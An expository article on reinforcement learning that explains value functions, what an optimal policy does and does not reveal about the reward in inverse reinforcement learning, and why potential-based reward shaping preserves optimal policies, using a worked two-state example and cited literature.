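# What an Optimal Policy Does and Does Not Determine About the Value Function

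## Policies, returns and value functions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can choose a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible over time. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A value function gives the total reward expected from each situation onward under a given policy. Anyone who has the best achievable value of every action can find a best policy by comparing those values, but a best policy on its own is compatible with many different sets of values.

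### The decision problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent acts in steps. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build it from five components:

- The states s are the situations the agent can be in.
- The actions a are the options open to the agent in a state.
- The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Together they make up the dynamics.
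- The reward r(s, a) is a number that the agent receives for taking action a in state s.
- The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step away counts for γ times its face value, a reward two steps away for γ² times, and so on.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

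Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well, writing r(s, a, s′). For fixed dynamics this adds nothing, because averaging over the next states gives a reward of the form r(s, a). But when the dynamics are not fixed, the same r(s, a, s′) can average to a different r(s, a) under different transition probabilities, as Batra (2026) points out in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*.

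As an example, consider a world with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Staying keeps the current state, and moving switches to the other one. Staying in B gives a reward of 1, every other state-action pair gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.5.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 |
| A | move | B | 0 |
| B | stay | B | 1 |
| B | move | A | 0 |

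### Return, value and advantage

A policy π (pi) gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to one action in each state.

The return G of a run is the sum of its rewards after discounting, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

An agent that starts in B and stays there forever collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. An agent that starts in A, moves once and then stays collects 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1. No run in this world can collect more than 2. Chi and colleagues give the general bound that if every reward lies between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

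Policies and dynamics can both involve chance, so two runs from the same state may bring different returns. Value functions average over them. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines two, with E standing for the expected value:

V(s) = E[G], when the run starts in s and the agent follows π

Q(s, a) = E[G], when the run starts in s, the agent first takes a, and then follows π

V is the worth of being in a state. Q, the Q-function, is the worth of doing a particular thing there, whether or not the policy would have done it. Each can be written in terms of the other:

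Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), summing over actions a

In words, the worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads, and the worth of a state is the average worth of the actions the policy takes there. The advantage is the difference between the two functions:

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

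Batra describes the advantage as the gain from taking an action once and then continuing with the policy, relative to following the policy from the start. Suppose the agent in the two-state world flips a fair coin between stay and move at every step. Its values are V(A) = 0.25 and V(B) = 0.75. In B, staying once and then going back to coin-flipping is worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.375, an advantage of 0.625. Moving is worth 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, an advantage of −0.625. The two cancel because, as Murphy shows, advantages weighted by the policy's own probabilities always average to zero.

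### Optimal policies

An optimal policy has a value at least as high as that of any other policy in every state. The existence of such a policy is less obvious than it sounds, since the best rule for one starting point might have been a poor rule for another. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions this conflict never arises. At least one deterministic policy is best everywhere at once. The two-state world has only four deterministic policies, so one can check by listing them:

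| In A | In B | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 0 | 2 |
| move | stay | 1 | 2 |
| stay | move | 0 | 0 |
| move | move | 0 | 0 |

Moving from A and staying in B is the only one of the four that does best in both states.

The value function of an optimal policy has its own symbol, V*, and the matching Q-function is Q*. V* satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which replaces the average over the policy's actions with a maximum:

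V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

For larger problems this equation does the work that the list of four policies did above. In B, staying for ever brings 2, which is already the ceiling, so V*(B) = 2. In A the agent can stay, which is worth 0 + 0.5 × V*(A), or move, which is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. If staying were the better option, V*(A) would have to equal half of itself, which is possible only at 0, and moving beats that. So V*(A) = 1, and the Q-values follow from one more step of arithmetic:

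| State | Action | Reward + 0.5 × V* of next state | Q* | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 + 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A | move | 0 + 0.5 × 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | stay | 1 + 0.5 × 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | move | 0 + 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

An optimal policy picks, in each state, an action with the highest Q*. The notation for this is the argmax:

π*(s) = argmax over a of Q*(s, a)

The max of a set of numbers is the largest number, and the argmax is the option that attains it. In B the max is 2 and the argmax is "stay". A policy that takes the argmax in every state is greedy with respect to Q*. Taking the argmax discards the Q-values themselves, so the choice in B would still be "stay" if its two Q-values were 200 and 199 instead of 2 and 0.5.

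Ties can produce several optimal policies. If staying in A gave a reward of 0.5 in the example, staying would be worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as moving. The agent could then do either, or choose at random, and its values would still be 1 in A and 2 in B. More generally, Batra states that a deterministic policy is optimal exactly when it chooses from the argmax set in every state, and *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (2026) restates the argument that every such policy has the same value function, V*.

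The Bellman optimality equation has only one solution, V*. Applying its right-hand side to any two functions multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ, which is less than 1. If both functions satisfy the equation, this leaves them unchanged, so the gap between them must be zero. Even if an MDP has many optimal policies, it therefore has only one V*, one Q* and one optimal advantage function.

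### From policy, dynamics and reward to value

For any fixed policy, optimal or not, finding V is a matter of solving linear equations. Write V as a column of numbers, one per state. Let r be the column of rewards that the policy collects in each state, and let P be the table whose rows give the probabilities of the next state under the policy. Then the value of each state is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, V = r + γPV. Solving for V gives the policy evaluation equation, in which I is the identity matrix:

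V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

Under the optimal policy of the two-state world, the agent is in B after one step wherever it starts, so both rows of P are (0, 1). The rewards are r = (0, 1). The matrix I − 0.5P has rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), and its inverse has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). Multiplying the inverse by r gives V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 2, as before.

The inverse (I − γP)⁻¹ equals the sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, so each entry is the expected discounted number of visits to one state from a given starting state. Starting from A, the agent visits A once and B for a discounted total of 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1. Starting from B, it visits B for a discounted total of 2 and never visits A. The value of a starting state is found by multiplying the discounted visits to each state by the reward there and adding the results. Because the rows of P are probability distributions and γ is below 1, the sum converges and the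 inverse always exists. Policy, dynamics and reward together therefore determine V exactly.

### Value without the reward

Someone who has the policy, the dynamics and the reward can always compute V from the policy evaluation equation, but the agent itself need not store V. In the example, the instructions "in A, move" and "in B, stay" are enough to act optimally, and neither contains a number. The textbook chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* describes learned policies that select actions without consulting a value function, although one may still help during training.

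The hard question is whether someone who sees the policy but not the reward can infer V. Trying to recover the reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) describes the typical data as a log of an expert's states, actions and next states, without the rewards. For example, an economist may have a record of which job offers workers accepted and want to infer their preferences. An engineer may have recordings of expert helicopter pilots and want a reward function that would train a machine to fly the same way.

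An optimal agent in the two-state world moves to B and stays there, so even the log does not show where moving from B would lead. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an agent who randomises over all actions does reveal both the policy and the dynamics in the long run, provided that every state can be reached from every other. Theoretical work therefore usually assumes the observer knows both and asks only about the reward.

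Cao and colleagues credit Rudolf Kalman with observing in 1964 that watching an ordinary optimal agent reveals only that its actions maximise Q, not that they are the only actions that do. In the example, this gives two inequalities, Q*(A, move) ≥ Q*(A, stay) and Q*(B, stay) ≥ Q*(B, move), for four unknown numbers. These inequalities do not constrain V* at all, as a construction in the same two-state world will show.

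Taking the argmax of Q* discards the information needed to recover the reward. An observer who had the whole table of Q* and knew the dynamics could compute the reward, since r(s, a) equals Q*(s, a) minus the discounted expected optimal value of the next state. For staying in B, that is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.

The missing numbers matter when the environment changes. Suppose there is now a toll for moving from A to B. The agent will accept any toll below 1, because the move is worth 1 and staying in A for ever is worth nothing. If staying in B gave a reward of 10 instead, the agent would accept any toll below 10. Its behaviour before the toll would be the same in both cases, so we couldn't use it to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues want the specific reward, rather than just any reward that fits the behaviour, because only the specific one supports predictions about a changed environment.

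Mathematicians describe such partial knowledge with the phrase "determined up to". Suppose a hiker records every climb and descent along a trail but does not know the altitude of the car park. The notes are enough to work out how much higher the summit is than the lake, but not the height of either above sea level. Adding 300 metres to every altitude gives another profile that fits the notes equally well, and every profile that fits differs from the true one by a constant. The notes therefore determine the altitudes up to an added constant, and knowing the true altitude of any one point would determine the rest.

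*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines what it means for an observation to determine the reward up to a set of changes. Two rewards must produce the same observation exactly when one of those changes turns the first reward into the second. The set therefore contains every change that leaves the observation the same, and no others. For an optimal policy, the set consists of all the changes to the reward that leave the policy optimal.

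Whether the remaining freedom does harm depends on the use. A hiker can ignore the constant when judging how tiring a walk will be, but not when judging the risk of altitude sickness. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues point out that any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is good enough for computing an optimal policy. Setting the toll, however, requires knowing more about the reward than which policies are optimal.

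## One optimal policy in a two-state world

Suppose an observer of the two-state world does not know the rewards but does know the dynamics, the discount factor and the optimal policy, which is to move from A and stay in B. Under the true rewards, the optimal values are V*(A) = 1 and V*(B) = 2. The observer cannot rule out any other pair of values, because for every pair, some reward function makes those values and this policy optimal.

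### Choosing the values first

Normally one starts with the rewards and works out the values. The construction goes the other way. Let Ψ (psi) be any function that assigns a number to each state, and set the rewards as follows:

- For the action that the policy takes in state s, r(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′).
- For every other action, r(s, a) is any number strictly less than the same expression, worked out for that action.

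In the two-state world each action leads to one known next state, so the sum has a single term. The two chosen actions get

r(A, move) = Ψ(A) − 0.5 Ψ(B)

r(B, stay) = Ψ(B) − 0.5 Ψ(B)

and the other two must satisfy

r(A, stay) < Ψ(A) − 0.5 Ψ(A)

r(B, move) < Ψ(B) − 0.5 Ψ(A)

Under these rewards, Ψ is the optimal value function V*. In each state s, the reward plus the discounted Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) for the chosen action and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. The maximum over actions is therefore Ψ(s), so Ψ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which only V* satisfies. Since only the chosen action attains the maximum, the policy is the only optimal one.

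Here are the rewards for three choices of Ψ, with the ceiling on each unused action in brackets:

| V*(A) | V*(B) | r(A, move) | r(B, stay) | r(A, stay) | r(B, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 (below 0.5) | 0 (below 1.5) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 (below 1) | 0 (below 1) |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 (below 5) | −6 (below −5) |

The first row is the original reward. In the second, the agent gets 1 whenever it follows the policy and 0 otherwise, so each state is worth 2. Cao and colleagues describe this kind of reward, which is positive for the best action in each state and zero for the rest. If the positive amount is the same in every state, the reward makes the chosen policy optimal whatever the MDP's dynamics. Every deterministic policy is therefore optimal for some reward function. With unequal amounts, this can fail. If moving from A gave 10 and staying in B gave 1, the agent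 would do better to leave B and collect the 10 again.

The third row reverses the order of the states' values. The agent collects 10 as it leaves A, then stays in B forever and gets nothing. It doesn't return to A because the move has a reward of −6 and being in A again is worth only 0.5 × 10 = 5. Staying in A forever, at 4 a step, is worth 8, while leaving is worth 10. B is therefore worth 10 less than A, even though the agent leaves A and settles in B. Seeing an agent move to a state doesn't show whether the state is valuable or the move itself is rewarded. Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

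The construction requires that rewards can be any size. If the observer also knew that every reward lay between 0 and 1, the third row would drop out, since no state could be worth more than 2. The policy would then exclude a few more pairs. For example, an agent that moves from A could not have V* = (2, 1.5), because moving is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. The policy would still not determine which state is worth more, since V* = (1.2, 0.8) and V* = (1, 2) both fit it.

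### Every reward that fits

The construction leaves out none of the rewards that make this policy the only optimal one. Take any such reward and let Ψ be its V*. Each chosen action then has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative one. If g is the size of the shortfall, the reward has the form

r(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′) − g(s, a)

where g(s, a) is zero for the chosen actions and positive for the others. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a counterpart for problems that end after a fixed number of steps, in which each step has its own value function. It credits the explicit formula to Metelli and colleagues (2021), and an earlier, implicit characterisation for problems without an end to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

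With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. The formula replaces them with n values and n(k − 1) gaps, which is the same total. In the two-state world, the observer starts with four unknown rewards and ends with two unknown values and two unknown gaps, knowing from the policy only that the gaps are positive. Learning V* would determine the rewards of the chosen actions, but each of the other rewards could still be anything below its upper bound.

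The feasible set is the set of all rewards that fit an agent's behaviour. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that no method can estimate this set efficiently when the number of states is large. This is true even in linear MDPs, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features.

### Optimality-preserving transformations

Skalse and colleagues describe the same freedom as a set of changes to the reward. A reward R₂ comes from another reward R₁ by an optimality-preserving transformation if there is a function Ψ on states such that, for every state s and action a,

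E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γ Ψ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁. The expectation is over the next state s′.

The inequality makes Ψ(s) an upper bound on the value of any action in s. The actions that were optimal under R₁ reach this bound, so Ψ is the new V*. Because equality holds only for those actions, no other action becomes optimal. The condition depends on R₁ only through its set of optimal actions, not through its reward values or its V*. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain informally that one can choose any new value function, then adjust the reward in any way that respects it and keeps the same actions optimal. Potential-based shaping, the best-known way of changing a reward without changing the optimal policy, is a special case.

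Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations if it gives every optimal action a positive probability. The set of all optimal policies determines the reward to exactly the same extent, because such a policy and the set can each be worked out from the other.

Ties give the observer slightly more information. Suppose staying in A gives a reward of 0.5, so that staying and moving are equally good there and the agent does both. Any reward function that fits this behavior must now make r(A, stay) equal to 0.5 Ψ(A), whereas before it only had to be less. If Ψ is (10, 0), for example, the reward for staying in A must be 5. The tie adds an equation for the reward but doesn't constrain V* any further.

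### Why the theorem needs an assumption about ties

An agent with two equally good actions need not use both. So if an observer only sees the agent move from A, staying there may be worse or just as good. Allowing for ties changes each "less than" in the construction to "less than or equal to", so the gaps can be zero.

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, since the agent's actions don't affect its return. Skalse and colleagues credit this observation to Ng and Russell. Russell had already recognised in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) that inferring a reward from behaviour is an ill-posed problem, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not single out one reward.

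Ng and Russell call the existence of so many solutions "degeneracy", and their remedy is to prefer a reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones. This excludes the zero reward but need not recover V*. Suppose that rewards in the two-state world lie between 0 and 1, and that the rule is to maximise the sum of the two gaps. The sum works out as

2 r(B, stay) − r(A, stay) − r(B, move)

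so the rule sets the reward for staying in B to 1 and the rewards for the unused actions to 0. The reward for moving from A has cancelled out. Setting it to 0 gives V* = (1, 2), setting it to 1 gives V* = (2, 2), and both have gaps that add up to 2.

To exclude such cases, Skalse and colleagues assume that the policy is "maximally supportive", meaning it takes every optimal action some of the time, so any action it never takes must be worse. Without this assumption, they note, sharing an optimal policy no longer sorts rewards into equivalence classes. The original reward shares an optimal policy with the zero reward, and the zero reward shares one with a reward that gives 1 only for staying in A. But the original reward and this last one share no optimal policy, because the original makes the agent settle in B and the other makes it settle in A.

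If the assumption is wrong, the observer will mistake optimal actions the agent never takes for inferior ones, but every action the observer judges optimal will be optimal. A policy computed from the inferred reward is therefore still optimal under the true reward, though the observer may miss other optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove that an optimal agent reliably reveals the full set of optimal policies only if it uses all its optimal actions.

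A second assumption concerns how often the agent takes each of the tied actions. An agent that is indifferent between staying in A and moving can mix the two in any proportion and remain optimal, so its proportion could encode the reward function. Suppose the rewards are 0.5 for staying in A, 0 for moving from A, 1 for staying in B and 0 for moving from B. Written to one decimal place and strung together without the decimal points, they give the digits 05001000. An agent that stays in A with probability 0.05001 is optimal, and anyone who knows the code can read the whole reward function from its policy.

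Skalse and colleagues point out that when several actions are equally good, the probability of choosing one of them could encode any reward function in its infinite decimal expansion. Even if the observer did not know the code, the policy would change with the reward even though the best actions stayed the same. They rule this out by assuming that the policy depends only on which actions are optimal in each state. Skalse and Abate likewise record which actions an optimal policy takes but not how often, since one would not normally expect the exact probabilities to carry information about the reward. The probabilities are informative only for agents that choose better actions more often.

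### What the policy does fix

Under these assumptions, an optimal policy determines the set of best actions in each state, and therefore the sign of every advantage, but not the size of the negative advantages.

In the original world, the reward for staying in A is 0. If that reward rose to 0.49, the agent would still move to B. At 0.5 it would be indifferent, and at 0.51 it would stay in A for ever. Cao and colleagues observe that an optimal agent's choices do not vary smoothly with the reward. Changes that do not reach such a threshold do not affect its behaviour.

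The size of the gaps starts to matter when circumstances change. Suppose staying in A pays −4 instead of 0. The policy is the same and V* is still (1, 2), but staying in A for ever now costs 8. The agent would accept any toll below 9 for moving to B, where before it would have refused a toll above 1. The ranking of the other policies changes too. These are their values, averaged over the two starting states:

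| In A | In B | Staying in A pays 0 | Staying in A pays −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | stay | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| stay | stay | 1 | −3 |
| move | move | 0 | 0 |
| stay | move | 0 | −6 |

Always staying is the second-best policy under the original reward and the third-best under the new one. Skalse and Abate prove that every MDP has pairs of rewards with the same optimal policies but different rankings of the rest, unless it has just one state and two actions. With one state and two actions, the ranking depends only on how often the agent takes the better action. In other MDPs, some optimal policies also determine the ranking. For example, if every action is optimal in every state, all policies are equally good.

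The ranking of suboptimal policies matters when training an agent on an inferred reward. As Skalse and colleagues note, learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just the set of optimal ones.

One bit is enough to specify a choice between two options. With k actions in each of n states, there are kⁿ deterministic policies, so identifying an optimal one takes at most n log₂ k bits, rounded up. The two-state world has 4 deterministic policies, and a world with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, so identifying an optimal policy takes at most 2 bits in the first and 20 bits in the second.

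By comparison, storing V* for that larger world as ten 32-bit numbers takes 320 bits, and storing Q* takes 1,280. Reporting every tie would add little, because four actions have 15 non-empty subsets, so a full list of the best actions in all ten states carries at most about 39 bits. Without some limit on the rewards, knowing the best actions doesn't narrow down V* at all, because each of the million policies is compatible with every possible V*.

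### When the observer sees only part of the policy

The analysis so far assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. Someone who only watches the agent learns what it does in the states it visits. For this case, Skalse and colleagues keep the same inequality but fix the list of best actions only in the visited states. In unvisited states, any action may be best, and the rewards are almost unconstrained. The one restriction is that rewards for leaving the visited states may have to offset the value of the unvisited states, since otherwise the agent would have gone there.

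In the two-state world, an agent that starts in B stays there forever, so the observer never sees it in A. Suppose that staying in A pays 100, which makes V*(A) equal to 200. Moving there from B would then be worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, minus the cost of the move. Staying in B is worth 2, so the agent will stay as long as the move costs more than 98. If the move costs 99, the observer sees the same behaviour as under the original reward. But an agent that started in A would now stay there, whereas under the original reward it would move to B.

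## Rewards changed without changing the best policy

An agent that earns a reward only at the end of a long task may act at random for a very long time before it collects anything, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The risk is that the agent learns to collect the added rewards and neglects the task. Potential-based shaping avoids this by adding rewards that cancel out along any run.

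### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, which required learning to balance and steer at the same time. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

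In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a line of four positions leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If each step forward earns an extra 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The agent can go forward and back forever, gaining 1 each time, so no finite reward for reaching the goal makes stopping optimal.

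The same problem arises in the two-state world. Suppose a designer who wants the agent to reach B adds a bonus of 4 for moving there from A. Starting from A, an agent that moves to B and stays now gets 4 + 1 = 5. An agent that keeps moving back and forth between the states gets 4 + 0.25 × 4 + … = 5.33, so the bonus makes shuttling better than staying in B.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward. Their repair is to choose a potential Φ (phi), which is any function that assigns a number to each state, and to add to each transition the term

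F(s, a, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 add 3 to the reward for each step forward and subtract 3 from the reward for each step back, so going forward and back still gives a total reward of −2.

With discounting, the correction also applies to an agent that stays put. In the two-state world, setting Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 8 gives the designer's bonus of 0.5 × 8 − 0 = 4 for moving to B. It also adds −8 for leaving B and 0.5 × 8 − 8 = −4 for each step the agent stays there. An agent that moves to B and stays collects the bonus of 4, then receives penalties with a discounted total of 4 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 4, which cancel the bonus.

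### Why the best action stays the same

Along a run, each potential appears twice with opposite signs. Over three steps, the added terms sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Over T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The shaped return G′ is then G − Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Averaging over runs gives, for any policy,

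V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Within a state, every action's value falls by the same amount, so the argmax and all the advantages stay the same. Every policy's value from a given starting state also falls by the same amount, so shaping preserves the ranking of all policies. Cutting the reward for staying in A to −4, the other change in the previous section, kept the best policy but reordered the rest.

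Klassen's slides give a different proof of the same result. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman optimality equation turns it into the equation for the shaped rewards, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Since that equation has only one solution, Q* − Φ is the new optimal Q-function.

Here are the rewards of the two-state world under two choices of potential:

| State | Action | Original reward | Shaped by Φ = (1, 2) | Shaped by Φ = (−9, 2) | Advantage in all three |
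|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | −0.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| A | move | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | move | 0 | −1.5 | −6.5 | −1.5 |
| | V* | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | |

The first potential is V* itself, which makes the value of both states zero. The shaped reward of each action then equals its advantage, so an agent can act optimally by comparing immediate rewards without looking ahead. Klassen concludes that a designer should aim for a potential close to V*.

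The second potential gives V* = (10, 0). The previous section reached the same values with rewards of 4 for staying in A and −6 for moving from B, but those rewards made each unused action worse than the best one by 1. Shaping cannot change the gaps between actions, so those rewards are not a shaped version of the original. Shaping can, however, turn V* into any chosen Ψ by using Φ = V* − Ψ, so an observer who knew the policy, the dynamics and every optimal advantage still could not work out V*.

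### What else could be added

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added term without the potential form may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". For each such term, there are some transition probabilities and an original reward for which adding it changes the best policy, though it may do no harm with others. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) state in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that in those cases the old and new sets of optimal policies have no member in common.

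No potential can add a bonus of 0.4 for staying in A without changing other rewards too. In the two-state world, this bonus alone leaves the best policy unchanged, because staying forever is worth 0.8 and moving to B is worth 1. But if moving from A works only half the time, trying until it succeeds is worth 2/3, so the best policy is to stay in A and collect 0.8. Without the bonus, the best policy would be to keep trying.

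The reasoning behind the converse is clearest in *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022), which compares shaping to a conservative force in physics, for which only the start and end of a path matter. If the added term F has the same discounted total along every endless run from a given state, Φ(s) can be defined as minus that total. Splitting off the first step gives −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′), which rearranges to the potential form. If instead two runs from the same state have different totals, one can choose original rewards that make the runs equally good, and adding F then makes one better than the other.

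The last step needs an environment in which the agent can choose between the two runs. Ng and colleagues guaranteed this by allowing any state to follow any other. Jenner and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough, namely that whenever two different next states are possible from a state, different actions can lead to them. A designer may know that a robot moves on a grid and cannot jump across it, without knowing where the walls are. Potentials are still the only terms that are safe to add for every layout. A designer who knows the dynamics exactly can use any of the optimality-preserving transformations from the previous section.

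### A better starting point for learning

Shaping leaves the best policy alone, but its purpose is to help an agent find that policy sooner. Ng and colleagues tested this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1, and there was no discounting. An attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Since an agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 units of progress per step, they estimated V* by

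Φ₀(s) = −(number of grid moves to the goal) / 0.8

On a 10-by-10 grid the start is 18 moves from the goal, so its potential would be −22.5. Each move closer to the goal raises the potential by 1.25, so heading towards the goal gives an expected bonus of 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, which offsets the penalty for the step. A good estimate of V* should have this effect, because it brings the shaped value of every state close to zero.

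Ng and colleagues also tried half of Φ₀, which is a poor estimate of V*. In a second task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps to reach the goal directly. It rises from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t once the agent has all four flags. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) recounts their conclusion that shaping can help even when the potential is far from V*.

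Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains where the help comes from. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, it moves one entry towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate in the next state, with a learning rate α (alpha) that sets how far:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

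Compare two learners that go through the same experiences. The first starts from a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. The second starts from Q₀ + Φ and receives none. Let D be the total change so far in each entry, and suppose it is the same for both learners. At the next step, the bracket for the first learner is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + D(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a)

and for the second it is

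r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + D(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − D(s, a)

Φ(s′) does not depend on the action a′, so it can come out of the maximum, and the two expressions are equal. Both learners therefore make the same change to D. Since D starts at zero for both, their values of D remain equal throughout.

The two Q-tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by the differences between Q-values treats the two tables identically. Wiewiora lists the greedy rule, the greedy rule with occasional random actions, and the soft-max rule, which takes actions with higher Q-values more often.

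In the two-state world, a shaped learner with Φ = (1, 2) and a table of zeros behaves like an unshaped learner that starts with estimates of 1 for both actions in A and 2 for both in B. With a learning rate of 1, the shaped learner corrects its whole table after trying each action once in each state. An unshaped learner that starts from zeros needs many tries, since its estimate for staying in B goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2.

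A poorly chosen potential has the same effect as poorly chosen initial Q-values. Wiewiora notes that when an agent has to reach a goal and its initial Q-values are too low, finding the goal even once can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, initial values that are too high keep this time polynomial. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes a similar problem in mazes, where rewarding an agent for getting closer to the goal can leave it stuck in a local optimum. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt found in 2024 that the length of the shortest path guided the agent better than simple distance.

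### The end of an episode

The proof relied on the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinking to zero. In many tasks the run stops after a finite number of steps, so the term remains. It depends on the state where the agent ends up, so it can change the best policy.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes a state with two exits. One leads to a goal with reward 0 and potential 1000, the other to a goal with reward 100 and potential 10. The current state has potential 0. After shaping, the first exit is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the wrong goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the first exit is worth 900 and the second 109.

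Setting the potential to zero at whatever state a run stops in fixes this, and the exits in the example are then worth 0 and 100 again. The rule applies whether a run reaches a goal or hits a time limit, and a state that ends one run can keep its usual potential in another. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that only moves the problem to the states one step before the end. Klassen's potential of 9 at the goal was harmless only because that example has a single goal and no discounting, so every run that finishes gains the same amount.

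### Scaling, shifting and reordering

Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every value and advantage by the same number, so the best policy stays the same in any environment. In the earlier toll example, raising the reward for staying in B from 1 to 10 changed V* from (1, 2) to (10, 20). Gleave and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if one is a scaled and shaped version of the other. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the dynamics.

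Adding a constant c to every reward adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every value. This change is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In the two-state world, setting c = 1 makes Φ = −2 and V* = (3, 4).

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, from a given starting state, shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy. The theorem is commonly misread as saying that a loop through the states brings no gain from shaping. In this case every loop gains 1 at each step, but the agent would gain just as much from doing anything else.

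Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when the agent controls how long the run lasts, because the agent stops receiving the constant when the run ends. On Ng and colleagues' grid, each step has a reward of −1, so the agent does best by reaching the goal as quickly as possible. Adding 1 to every reward makes each step worth 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to hurry. Adding 2 makes each step worth 1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

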